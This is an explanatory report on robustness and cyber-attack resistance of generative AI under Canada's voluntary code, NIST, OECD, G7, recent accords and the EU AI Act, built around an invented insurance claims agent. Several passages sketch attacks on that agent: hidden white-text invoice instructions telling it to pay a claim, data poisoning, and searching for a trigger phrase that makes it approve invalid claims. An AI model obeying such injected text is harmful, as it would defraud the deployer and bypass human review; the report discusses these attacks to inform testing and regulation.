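# Robustness of generative AI systems to unforeseen tasks and cyber attacks as a governance requirement

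## What does it mean for a generative AI system to be robust?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, computer code or other content in response to input from a person or another program. In ordinary engineering usage, a robust system is one that keeps working under conditions its designers did not have in mind. Those who write rules for AI ask for robustness, often together with protection against cyber attacks. Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked for both in a voluntary code of conduct in September 2023. Under the heading "Validity and Robustness", ISED (2023) wrote that systems should operate as intended and be secure against cyber attacks, and that their behaviour in the tasks and situations they are likely to meet should be "understood". The clause about likely tasks is weaker than it looks, because it requires only understanding.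 A company that understood that its system fails on handwritten invoices would meet the wording of that clause, though not of the one about operating as intended.

In this report, the model is the trained network, such as a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The system is the model together with its instructions, data stores, tools, filters and interface. A prompt is whatever goes into the model, whether a person typed it or software assembled it from several sources. If the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as sending email or making payments, the system is an agent. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, and the deployer, which can be the same organisation, puts it to use. Canadian documents call the deployer the "manager".

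Suppose an insurer has a claims assistant that only its staff use. The assistant reads customers' emails and attachments, looks up their policies, and can approve payments up to $500. The insurer is the deployer, and the assistant is an agent because it can approve payments. Its prompt might contain the insurer's standing instructions, a question from a claims handler, the text of a customer's email, and two pages of policy wording.

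The assistant is invented but plausible. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents have worked on food-spoilage claims in Australia since July 2025, with a threshold of 500 Australian dollars, and a person makes every payout decision. Allianz automates more in German pet insurance, where 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The invented assistant has roughly the same limit as the Australian system and, somewhat like the German one, can pay claims without a person's approval.

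### Validity, robustness and cybersecurity

ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems*, a companion to the Canadian code, gives the plainest definitions. A system is valid when it performs as intended in the uses for which it was designed, and robust when it performs as intended across many kinds of scenarios, including "diverse or unusual" ones. The claims assistant is valid if it handles a burst pipe and a typed plumber's invoice as a competent claims handler would. It is robust if it still does so when the invoice is a dark, sideways photograph.

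Both definitions depend on the phrase "as intended", so someone must first decide what the system is intended to do. Without that decision, robustness is easy to achieve but worthless, because an assistant that refused every claim would behave consistently under any conditions.

Cybersecurity is protection against deliberate attempts to alter a system's behaviour, steal its data or disable it. It overlaps with robustness but is not part of it. A thief who copies the insurer's claim files has breached its security, but the assistant's decisions may all still be correct.

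Machine-learning researchers and lawyers use the word "robustness" differently, which causes much confusion. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found the term "ill-defined" across machine learning, with two main branches, adversarial and natural. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail. Natural, or non-adversarial, robustness concerns noise and changes not intended as an attack. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ in format from those the model was trained on. They interpret the non-adversarial branch as corresponding to what lawyers call robustness, and the adversarial branch as part of cybersecurity.

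A buyer who reads that a model is "robust" should therefore ask what it is robust against. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of agents under rewording, tool failures and format changes, and states that it does not evaluate attacks. A good score on these tests is not evidence about security, and the paper does not present it as such.

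### An odd input, an unplanned task, an attacker

An input may be unusual only because it is rare in the data on which developers trained or tested the system, a mismatch known as distribution shift. An insurer's system may face this after a hailstorm, when many people who have never claimed before write in at once. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied such shifts in a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models. They trained small open models on prompts from one period, user group or region, and compared each with an otherwise identical model trained on prompts from the setting in which both were tested. On average, the model trained on prompts from a different setting lost 73% of these comparisons. This figure is not a fall in accuracy, and the models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so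 we can't infer much from it about how far a leading commercial model's performance would drop. But it does suggest that real users differ enough, over time and from place to place, for the difference to matter.

Users also give generative AI systems tasks that nobody planned for. For example, a claims handler might paste in a letter from a customer's solicitor and ask the assistant whether the company should settle. Nobody designed or tested the assistant for this task, and nobody prohibited it, so the assistant will very likely produce a fluent answer. ISED's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* describes the systems within the code's scope as adaptable to many uses, "including uses for which they were not specifically trained". Openness to unplanned tasks is therefore part of what brings a system under the code.

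Robustness also covers deliberate attacks. For example, a customer could hide white text on a white invoice, saying that the claim has passed review and that the assistant should pay it. This is prompt injection, which uses text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters data that the system learns from or consults. Outsiders can attack the assistant even though only staff use it, because the model reads customers' emails.

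These causes are fairly easy to separate in a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Suppose the insurer uses one to sort photographs of cars into "damaged" and "undamaged". A blurred photograph is an unusual input. An unplanned task cannot arise, because no photograph is a request for something else. An attacker can alter a photograph to change its label, but researchers can set a limit on the alteration and count the wrong labels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite a typical limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel, and say that even this well-defined problem remains largely unsolved.

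Suppose the claims assistant receives this email: "The form wouldn't upload. Your branch said you can settle this one directly, $480, same account as before." It may come from an honest customer with a broken web browser, it may be a legitimate request for a procedure that the developers never built, or it may be attempted fraud. The words could be the same in each case. The cases differ in the sender's purpose and in whether anyone at the branch really said so, but neither is in the text. A system that accepts any text receives documents, requests and attacks through the same input.

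Failure is also less clearly defined for a general-purpose language model. Such a model has no single task to be measured against, as Rando and colleagues point out, and whether a free-form answer counts as harmful is a matter of judgement. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that an evaluator has to compare whole distributions of possible responses, since the same prompt can yield many. It is also unclear what counts as unusual for such a model. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the mixture of training data is usually opaque, so it is hard to say which situations it covers, and a model can look robust merely because a test resembles its training data.

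Robustness is easier to define for a system with a specific job than for the model inside it. An insurer can check whether its assistant paid a claim that the policy excludes, even though there is no equally clear test for "harmful output" in general.

### The robustness gap

The basic measure of robustness is the share of ordinary test cases the system gets right minus the share of changed cases it gets right. If the claims assistant decides 95% of ordinary claims correctly and 83% of unusual ones, its robustness gap is 12 percentage points.

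The gap should be reported with the baseline, because a much worse assistant that fell from 50% to 38% would have the same 12-point gap but lose nearly a quarter of its successes. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide the lower score by the baseline, which gives 0.87 for the claims assistant (83/95) and 0.76 for the worse one. Both measures are valid, but they can rank systems differently.

A robustness test also needs both changes that should leave the answer the same and changes that should reverse it. A spelling mistake in an email should not affect whether an insurance policy covers a loss, but moving the date of the loss to a day after the policy lapsed should. An assistant that never changes its answer will look robust on a test made only of spelling mistakes. *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of six language models on 3,780 synthetic insurance claims, includes pairs of files in which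 one fact differs and the correct judgement flips. It groups judgements into broad stages, such as what caused the loss and whether the policy covers it. When a model had judged a stage correctly and the altered fact called for the opposite judgement, it failed to switch in 28.57% to 39.98% of cases, depending on the model.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the wording of six multiple-choice tests without changing the questions' meaning. One group of changes included typing errors and split words. For each model, the most damaging type of change in that group lowered scores by an average of 6.49 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.32 points for GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may overstate or understate the drop for today's systems. A more lasting result is that a single type of alteration changed the models'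 ranking in 63% of cases. A deployer who picks the top model on a clean test may therefore not have picked the best one for messages that contain errors.

Results for agents are more mixed. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, making tools fail at random, renaming and reordering data fields, and rephrasing instructions. Most of the models coped well with the broken tools and altered formats, but they differed much more in how well they handled rephrased instructions. This is a concern for an insurer, whose customers phrase the same request in many ways. The set of alterations was small, as the researchers acknowledge, which may partly explain the good results on formats.

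A single overall gap can still hide the most important failure. Suppose the insurer's test contains 1,000 unusual claims, 100 of which come with handwritten invoices. The assistant gets 60 of those 100 right and 770 of the other 900 (85.6%), which gives the 83% overall accuracy cited earlier. That is 12 points below the 95% baseline, but for customers with handwritten invoices the gap is 35 points. Because their claims are only a tenth of the test, they lower the overall figure by less than three points. If they were a fiftieth, they would lower it by about half a point, which a reader of the average would be unlikely to notice.

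*Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning* (2021) calls this hidden stratification, because aggregate accuracy often obscures how mistakes are distributed across groups. In *InsClaimBench*, for example, Kimi-K2.6 correctly decided whether to pay or refuse 86.80% of car claims but 69.91% of medical ones. The remedy is to report results by group. This is simple for known groups, including obvious ones such as handwritten inputs, but it misses groups that nobody has thought of.

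Whether a given score is good enough also depends on whether a person reviews the system's output before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful helper but, as Rabanser and colleagues observe, unacceptable when it works alone. The claims assistant works in both ways. A handler can catch a mistake in its draft recommendation on a $5,000 claim, but it approves $400 for spoiled food on its own, so a mistake there leads to a wrong payment.

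### Average case and worst case

Everything so far has concerned averages, and averages are the right thing to look at when variation comes about by chance. They are the wrong thing when somebody chooses the input. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) sets out the difference for image classifiers. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. For chance damage, take a set C of corruptions such as blur or noise, and compute

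average over c in C of P[f(c(x)) = y],

that is, the probability of a correct label, averaged over the kinds of damage. For an attacker, allow any alteration δ smaller than some budget b, and compute

minimum over δ smaller than b of P[f(x + δ) = y].

When an attacker chooses the alterations, robustness depends on the system's minimum performance rather than its average. Even a very rare damaging alteration matters if it falls within the attacker's budget and the attacker can find it.

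Suppose a certain phrase makes the claims assistant approve claims it should refuse, and the phrase appears by accident in one invalid claim in 1,000. If the insurer receives 2,000 invalid small claims a year, it can expect two wrong payments from this flaw, costing at most $1,000. Someone who knows the phrase will put it in every email. Two hundred false claims at $500 each would cost the insurer $100,000, while the assistant's average score on ordinary traffic would stay the same. An attacker who doesn't know the phrase can search for it. If each try independently has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 1,000 tries is about 63%. The insurer might notice a thousand odd emails from one address, but that protection would come from the surrounding system, not from the model's accuracy.

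The insurer can therefore learn almost nothing about attackers from the 12-point gap, however carefully it measured the gap. The same is true of the figures in *Brittlebench*, which record the worst result from a short, fixed list of alterations. This is a harsher standard than the average, but much weaker than a determined attacker's search.

For language models, researchers have not even agreed on a budget b. An attacker can put any text into the prompt, and Rando and colleagues note that researchers almost always leave this choice unbounded. The minimum is then taken over every possible input, so no test can compute it. A successful attack shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but a failed attack rules out only that particular attempt.

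## What do the voluntary frameworks ask for, and of whom?

If no test can establish a language model's worst case, nobody can fully verify a promise that a system built on it is secure. Canada's code still contains such a promise, and ISED does not indicate how secure a system must be or against what kind of attacker. But signatories commit only to "working to achieve" the code's outcomes, so a successful attack on a company's system does not by itself mean that the company has broken the code.

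Signatories also commit to adopting eighteen measures, four of them under "Validity and Robustness". This commitment is firmer, since a company either carried out a test or did not.

### What counts as a likely situation?

ISED asks signatories to understand a system's behaviour only in tasks and situations it is "likely" to meet. These can't be limited to the tasks the developers built the system for, because ISED's FAQ gives openness to other tasks as one reason the code covers these systems. The solicitor's letter, for example, is a likely task for a capable claims assistant, even though nobody planned for it. To satisfy the clause, a company has to find out how people use its system.

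Whether a system is likely to meet a rare situation depends on how often it is used. A chatbot that receives a million requests a day has about a 63% chance of meeting a one-in-a-million request that day, and will almost certainly meet one within a week. An insurer that handles 20,000 claims a year would wait 50 years on average for a one-in-a-million claim. The developer of a popular chatbot therefore has to understand far rarer situations than the insurer does, even though the word "likely" applies to both. The Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), the consultation draft of the code, similarly notes that widely deployed systems meet a broader range of contexts and may be more exposed to misuse and attacks.

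The claims assistant itself probably falls under the code. ISED says that a general-purpose system adapted to one job, such as customer service, usually carries a narrower range of risks, but it still expects companies to deal with them. The FAQ excludes only tools for specific, low-risk functions, such as grammar correction, and an assistant that can pay out $500 without a person's approval is hard to call low-risk.

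### Four measures, mostly for developers

ISED specifies whether each measure applies to developers, deployers (which it calls "managers"), or both, with separate assignments for systems available for public use. The assignments for robustness and security are as follows.

| Measure | Developers | Deployers of public systems | Deployers of other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test in varied ways, across many tasks and contexts, before deployment | Yes | No | No |
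| Carry out adversarial testing to find vulnerabilities | Yes | No | No |
| Assess cybersecurity risk, including data poisoning, and take proportionate measures | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benchmark the model against recognised standards | Yes | No | No |

The varied testing is meant to "measure performance and ensure robustness". Testing can ensure robustness only if the developer fixes the problems it finds or withholds the system, and ISED sets no score below which a developer should do either. The measure also applies only before deployment, so if a developer later replaced the model, it would apply again only if the developer treated the replacement as a new deployment.

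Adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. ISED does not specify who should carry out the attacks, for how long, or with what knowledge of the system, so a developer could claim to have met the measure after an afternoon of basic testing. These details largely determine how much confidence a clean result justifies, because a failed attack rules out only that attempt.

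The cybersecurity measure names data poisoning but not prompt injection, which is plainly also a cybersecurity risk for generative AI systems. A specialist would include prompt injection anyway, but a deployer with no specialist on staff might well overlook it.

Benchmarking applies to "the model's performance", whereas the other three measures apply to systems or do not specify what they apply to. An insurer can learn from a benchmark how the model performs on someone else's test questions, but not how it performs with the insurer's own instructions, policy database and payment tool. ISED also does not name any recognised standards.

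Whether the four measures apply to the insurer depends on who built the assistant. In its guide for managers, ISED describes developers as organisations that design and develop AI systems or their components, and notes that one system can have several. If the insurer's staff connected a commercial model to the claims files and the payment tool, the insurer is a developer as well as a deployer, and all four measures apply. If it bought the finished assistant, it is only a deployer, and none of them applies because the public can't use the assistant.

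Such an insurer must still assess foreseeable harm under the code, including harm from malicious use, but only developers must put safeguards in place against malicious use. The insurer must also monitor the assistant for harmful uses or impacts, and then inform the developer or restrict how people use it. It is doubtful whether this covers an attack, because the FAQ refers cybersecurity incidents to a separate measure, under "Validity and Robustness", which this insurer does not have to take. If the insurer discovers hidden payment instructions in a batch of invoices, no measure clearly obliges it to tell the developer, apart from a general one about sharing information on risk management. ISED probably did not intend this gap, and a sensible insurer would report the attack anyway.

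The code is even more selective about who should provide evidence. Only developers of public systems are expected to arrange third-party audits before release and publish information on capabilities and limitations. Developers of other systems should still give guidance on proper use to the companies that deploy those systems.

### What changed between the draft and the code

The August 2023 draft spread these duties more widely. Developers, deployers and operators were all to use appropriate cybersecurity measures to "prevent or identify adversarial attacks on the system", with no exception for systems closed to the public. All three were also to ensure that internal and independent audits took place both before and after a system went into operation. Testing across tasks and contexts, including red-teaming, was already asked only of developers.

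In the final text, ISED merged deployers and operators into "managers" and exempted managers of non-public systems from the cybersecurity measure. It replaced preventing or identifying attacks with assessing risk and mitigating it in proportion, and kept the audits only for developers of public systems, before release. The stated outcome is now that systems are "secure against cyber attacks", which is more absolute than anything in the draft. But it is less demanding about how systems perform across the contexts they are likely to meet. In the draft, the government described it as critical that systems be "resilient" in those contexts, while the code calls only for their behaviour there to be understood.

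The consultation probably explains the changes. ISED's *What We Heard*, which summarises feedback from 92 groups and individuals, reports that some participants wanted the code to leave out systems used only inside an organisation, because these have fewer users and fewer uses. A number found the distinction between deployers and operators unclear. Others warned that small businesses would struggle with red-teaming and multiple lines of defence, and that lower-risk applications did not need them. ISED does not attribute the changes to these comments, but the changes fit them closely. ISED kept internal systems in the code but no longer applied the security measure to those who run them.

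The argument from fewer users is a good one for misuse, because an employee who asks the assistant for something improper can be identified, has a manager, and can lose her job. It is weaker for attacks that arrive in customers' emails and attachments.

ISED later filled part of this gap with advice. Its guide for managers, announced by the industry minister on 6 March 2025 according to the National Law Review, suggests that they consider adversarial testing and regular testing for malfunctions. This suggestion is among the safety measures, so it applies to deployers of internal systems too. The guide also recommends testing against varied real inputs and in difficult conditions, retesting after significant updates, recording the system's limitations, and checking critical outputs where mistakes would be serious. For an insurer that buys its assistant, the most useful suggestion may be to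 require suppliers to document their testing methods and the system's known limitations, because a supplier is more likely to produce such documents before the sale than after.

The guide is less helpful on attacks. It repeats the code's reference to data poisoning, then lists security testing protocols, automated scanning, regular audits, plans for responding to breaches, monitoring, and general good practice. A company would take the same steps to protect a payroll database. The list does not explain to deployers what poisoned data might look like, or that an email can carry instructions to the model.

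### Who has signed

The code took effect on 27 September 2023 (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct relating to advanced generative AI*, 2023). More than 30 organisations had joined by November 2024, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister. By June 2026 the list had 46 names, including Cohere, a Canadian company that builds large language models, IBM, Salesforce, the bank CIBC, the telephone company TELUS, several research institutes, and the body that regulates Quebec's real-estate brokers. The 2024 briefing's version of the robustness outcome omits the code's clause on security against cyber attacks, perhaps because the wording was taken from earlier principles.

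OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have not signed ISED's voluntary code. ISED's FAQ gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of systems that should be subject to the code, but none of the four companies behind them has signed. Unfamiliarity with the code can't fully explain the missing signatures, because Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the consultation.

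These absences matter more for robustness than for some other parts of the code, because three of the four robustness measures apply only to developers. If a Canadian bank builds on a model from a company that hasn't signed, that company has made no promise under the code to test it. The bank, as developer of the finished system, would have to do the testing itself, with less access to the model. Companies that haven't signed may well test their models more thoroughly than ISED asks, but they would do so under their own policies or other agreements, and a Canadian customer couldn't use the code to hold them to it.

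### After the bill died

ISED wrote the code as a temporary "bridge" to regulations under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains that the bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election. The code remained in place, but a new Parliament would have to start again with a new bill.

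The government's strategy of June 2026 does not revive AIDA. A law firm, in commentary republished on Mondaq, interprets the strategy as a turn towards narrower instruments such as privacy law, online safety, standards, certification and government purchasing. Two bills already before Parliament follow this pattern. Bill C-36 would replace the federal privacy law for businesses, and Bill C-34 would put duties on social media and certain chatbot services, mainly about harmful content and harmful chatbot behaviour. As the firm describes them, neither bill would create a general duty to test AI systems for robustness.

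Certification is the part of the strategy that could come closest to a robustness requirement. ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promises a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy products. It also promises $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will carry out transparent evaluations of models, and renewed funding for the national standards body so that testing and certification can be based on standards. Certification would at least let someone other than the developer decide whether a product passes. But the strategy sets no criteria for the program, and a law firm's commentary on Mondaq says it is unclear whether the government has prepared legislation to support it. The program could do more for robustness than the voluntary code has done if it covers how a product handles unexpected inputs and attacks,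 such as blurred photographs and hostile emails, but it will do very little if it covers only whether the company has a policy on them.

The Canadian government consulted the public on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September 2026. According to ISED's *Government of Canada launches public consultation on AI transparency* (2026), the topics included clearer information about systems' capabilities and limitations, the tracking of serious incidents, and better ways to follow what AI agents do.

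### How other frameworks word the requirement

Canada's code is one of several voluntary texts, and the others divide the subject differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The G7 governments published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and added a *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* in July 2024.

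| Text | Range of situations | Attacks named | Who has the duty | Proof asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | Tasks and situations the system is likely to meet | Data poisoning | Mostly developers; deployers of public systems for cybersecurity risk | Audit before release and published limitations, for developers of public systems |
| OECD principles | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, other adverse conditions | None | Everyone with an active part in the system's life, according to role | Traceable records of data, processes and decisions |
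| G7 code | The system's whole life, with no list of conditions | None by name; protection for model weights, algorithms, servers and datasets | Developers of advanced systems | Technical documentation; public reports on evaluations and limitations |
| NIST framework | A broad set of conditions, including unanticipated uses | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, theft of models or training data | Everyone with an active part in the system's life | Demonstrated validity and reliability; documented limits and security evaluation |
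| NIST generative AI profile | As in the framework, with a warning against generalising from narrow tests | Direct and indirect prompt injection, data poisoning and others | Varies with the suggested action | Records of testing, including red-teaming against named attacks |

The OECD's "foreseeable" covers more than Canada's "likely". An insurer can foresee a forged invoice even if only one customer in 10,000 sends one. NIST goes further, counting good performance in uses "not initially anticipated" among the goals of robustness. Taken literally, this is impossible to meet, since nobody can test a system for a use that nobody has thought of. NIST makes it more reasonable by adding that a system in an unexpected setting should perform in ways that minimize potential harm to people. Limiting harm is often easier than getting the answer right. When the handler pastes in the solicitor's letter,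 the assistant can limit harm by declining to advise and suggesting the legal department, even if it cannot judge the case. Canada's code contains nothing equivalent, since its clause on likely tasks calls only for understanding.

The table also shows a trade-off in assigning duties. The OECD and NIST address everyone involved, which avoids gaps like the one for deployers of internal systems. But if the insurer and its supplier are both responsible for robustness "according to role", each may assume the other has tested the assistant on handwritten invoices. ISED marks each measure Yes or No, which can assign a duty to the wrong party or to no one, but anyone can see the assignment and dispute it.

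The NIST profile is the most useful of these texts at naming attacks for someone who has to secure a system that reads email. It explains that prompt injection can be direct, when the attacker types the instructions, or indirect, when the system retrieves material that contains them, and it recommends adversarial testing against prompt injection. ISED could not have drawn on the profile in 2023, but its 2025 guide lists the profile as a resource, so a diligent Canadian deployer can find the right advice by following that reference.

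Unlike the binding EU AI Act, none of the texts sets a level of performance that a system must reach or a penalty for failure. The G7 code has come closest to routine reporting. In February 2025 the OECD opened a scheme in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code, and it publishes these self-reported answers.

### Two agreements from autumn 2026

Several of the companies missing from Canada's list have since signed other voluntary texts. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. As reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, it commits companies to processes ensuring that their technology "behaves as intended", which is close to ISED's wording for the first part of its outcome. The signatories also promise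 that their models will not hack other systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. The stated controls do not include protecting the models themselves from hackers, although a company could hardly keep its agents out of other people's systems if any web page could redirect them.

The accord asks for more checking than Canada's code does. Each company agrees to an internal team that tests its controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as the company intended, so a company that sets low goals for them can pass. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

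Canada joined a second agreement on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society organisations as the first signatories. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta or Amazon. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, with a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols and stress-test results. This would help deployers such as insurers, who often have to compare models using suppliers' descriptions of different tests. But the framework does not exist yet, and because the declaration concerns frontier models, the published findings would cover the model behind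 the insurer's assistant but not the payment tool.

### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies. These included internal and external security testing before release, and protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. More companies joined later, for a total of 16. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

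These scores measure disclosure, not conduct. A company may guard its weights well without saying how, sometimes for reasonable security reasons. A zero therefore doesn't show that a company broke its promise, only that outsiders couldn't tell two years later whether it had kept it. A commitment that outsiders can't check gives customers little to rely on. The result has some bearing on Canada because Cohere, IBM and Salesforce made both sets of commitments. If anything, Canada's code would be harder to score, because it doesn't require companies to report to ISED, names no body to check compliance, and doesn't ask developers to publish anything for systems closed to the public.

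The case for voluntary codes rests partly on speed. ISED went from a draft in August 2023 to a code in force by the end of September, whereas Parliament had had AIDA since June 2022 and never passed it. Another argument is that researchers do not agree on how to measure robustness in language models, so a statute that fixed a test today might oblige companies to keep passing it after it had become meaningless. ISED similarly defends the code's general wording as leaving room for companies with different profiles and uses. Small firms also have a reason to prefer voluntary codes, since an obligation to commission red-teaming could cost a ten-person company more than its product earns.

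The critics' main objection is that nobody checks whether signatories keep their commitments. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, says he has nothing against the content of the Paris declaration, but that it will never work without regulators to check on the signatories. He adds that such arrangements have not worked before. He offers no measurements to support this expert judgement, though the scores for the White House commitments are consistent with it. In 2023, some participants in ISED's own consultation also doubted whether firms would adhere to a voluntary code.

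Another weakness is that companies choose whether to join. The companies most willing to sign probably already follow most of the code, so a long list of signatories may reflect very little change in behaviour. Comparing signatories' testing before and after they signed would help settle this, but the code does not require them to publish the necessary records.

The argument from speed is sound for a code that a law will soon replace, and its supporters first made it about such a code. In its *Submission to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED)*, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce asked that the code remain voluntary, non-binding and in effect until AIDA received royal assent. Now that AIDA is gone, the same request would keep the code voluntary with no end date. The technical argument holds up better, but it counts against writing a fixed test into law, not against a duty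 to test with current methods and show someone the results.

For now, a Canadian deployer that wants an enforceable promise has to get it from its supplier by contract. The commentary on Mondaq that found no near-term return to AIDA recommends that organisations check what their AI vendors will commit to on security, auditability and continuity of service. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small insurance broker that buys the same assistant by credit card will probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

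## Which laws make robustness and resistance to attack binding?

Unlike Canada, the European Union legally requires some companies to make their AI systems robust and secure. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets this requirement and allows authorities to fine companies that don't comply. Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems, meaning those with a listed sensitive use or in a safety-relevant product. Article 55 covers the largest general-purpose models. Most other generative AI systems fall under neither article. In July 2026, the EU postponed Article 15 until December 2027 at the earliest.

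The duties in Article 15 fall on the provider, the organisation that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a system for its own staff is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

### Which generative systems are high-risk?

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how capable its model is. Nolte and colleagues describe two ways a system can qualify. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act and it poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The listed uses include recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring and law enforcement.

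In insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, not the payment of claims for burst pipes. Article 15 would therefore not apply if the insurer used its claims assistant in the EU, even though the assistant can pay out $500 without a person's approval. The EU's data protection regulation would still require the insurer to secure the personal data in its claim files, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act would require it, as a financial firm, to manage and test the risks in its IT systems. Neither law specifies how well a language model must handle unusual inputs, such as a sideways invoice.

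The insurer might build a second system, a pricing assistant based on a commercial language model, that reads applicants' health questionnaires and doctors' letters and proposes a health insurance premium for an underwriter to approve. This system is high-risk, and the insurer is its provider. Article 6 exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles individuals, as this one does.

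### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act gives no figure for any of the three, and Nolte and colleagues point out that it does not define "consistent" or "lifecycle" either. They suggest that low variance over time could count as consistency. That measure works only alongside a required level of performance. If the pricing assistant proposes the right premium in 95% of cases one month and 83% the next, it is less consistent than a system that stays at 83%, but it is still the better system.

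Consistency is harder to achieve for security than for accuracy. A system can become easier to attack without any change to its model, code or data, because attackers have discovered a new technique. To keep security at the same level, the provider has to keep testing the system and changing its defences.

Paragraph 2 requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which providers tested the system.

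The provider chooses the metric, and Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under some metrics than others. Suppose the insurer counts a proposed premium as right if it is within 20% of an experienced underwriter's figure. The assistant might then score 96% on typed letters and 94% on handwritten ones, a gap of two points. If only premiums within 5% count as right, the scores might be 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points. The insurer could truthfully declare either gap, so a reader would need to know the metric to interpret it.

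Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers must take technical and organisational measures. They may use backup plans, such as sending an underwriter a letter that the assistant can't read.

The same paragraph contains a rule on feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. The rule covers systems that continue to learn after their release. A commercial language model usually doesn't change its weights while customers use it, but the pricing assistant might store its past proposals and look them up as examples, so one wrong premium could lead to others. It is unclear whether adding to a data store counts as learning. According to Nolte and colleagues, providers may have to deal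 with feedback loops under paragraph 1 even if a system does not learn in use, because the loops can reduce its accuracy. Paragraph 1 is a sounder basis for the duty than a broad reading of "learn".

Paragraph 5 concerns cybersecurity. Systems must be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change what a system is used for, what it produces or how well it works. Technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to these threats:

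- data poisoning of the training data;
- model poisoning, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training;
- inputs designed to make the model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples or model evasion;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data;
- "model flaws".

The last item, "model flaws", is puzzling because it describes a property of the model, while the others are things an attacker does. Nolte and colleagues note that "flaw" usually means a coding error in software, whereas the attacks in the list work on models that function properly. They propose interpreting model flaws as those that make AI-specific vulnerabilities exploitable. This fits the context, but it makes the term a catch-all, since almost any successful attack on a model would reveal such a flaw. A provider therefore can't draw up a test plan for model flaws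 as it can for data poisoning.

Paragraph 5 also omits the organisational measures that paragraph 4 requires. This is strange for a generative system, because requiring a person to approve every unusual premium may protect the insurer better than any filter. The omission matters less because Article 26 requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, so a provider can write the approval rule into those instructions.

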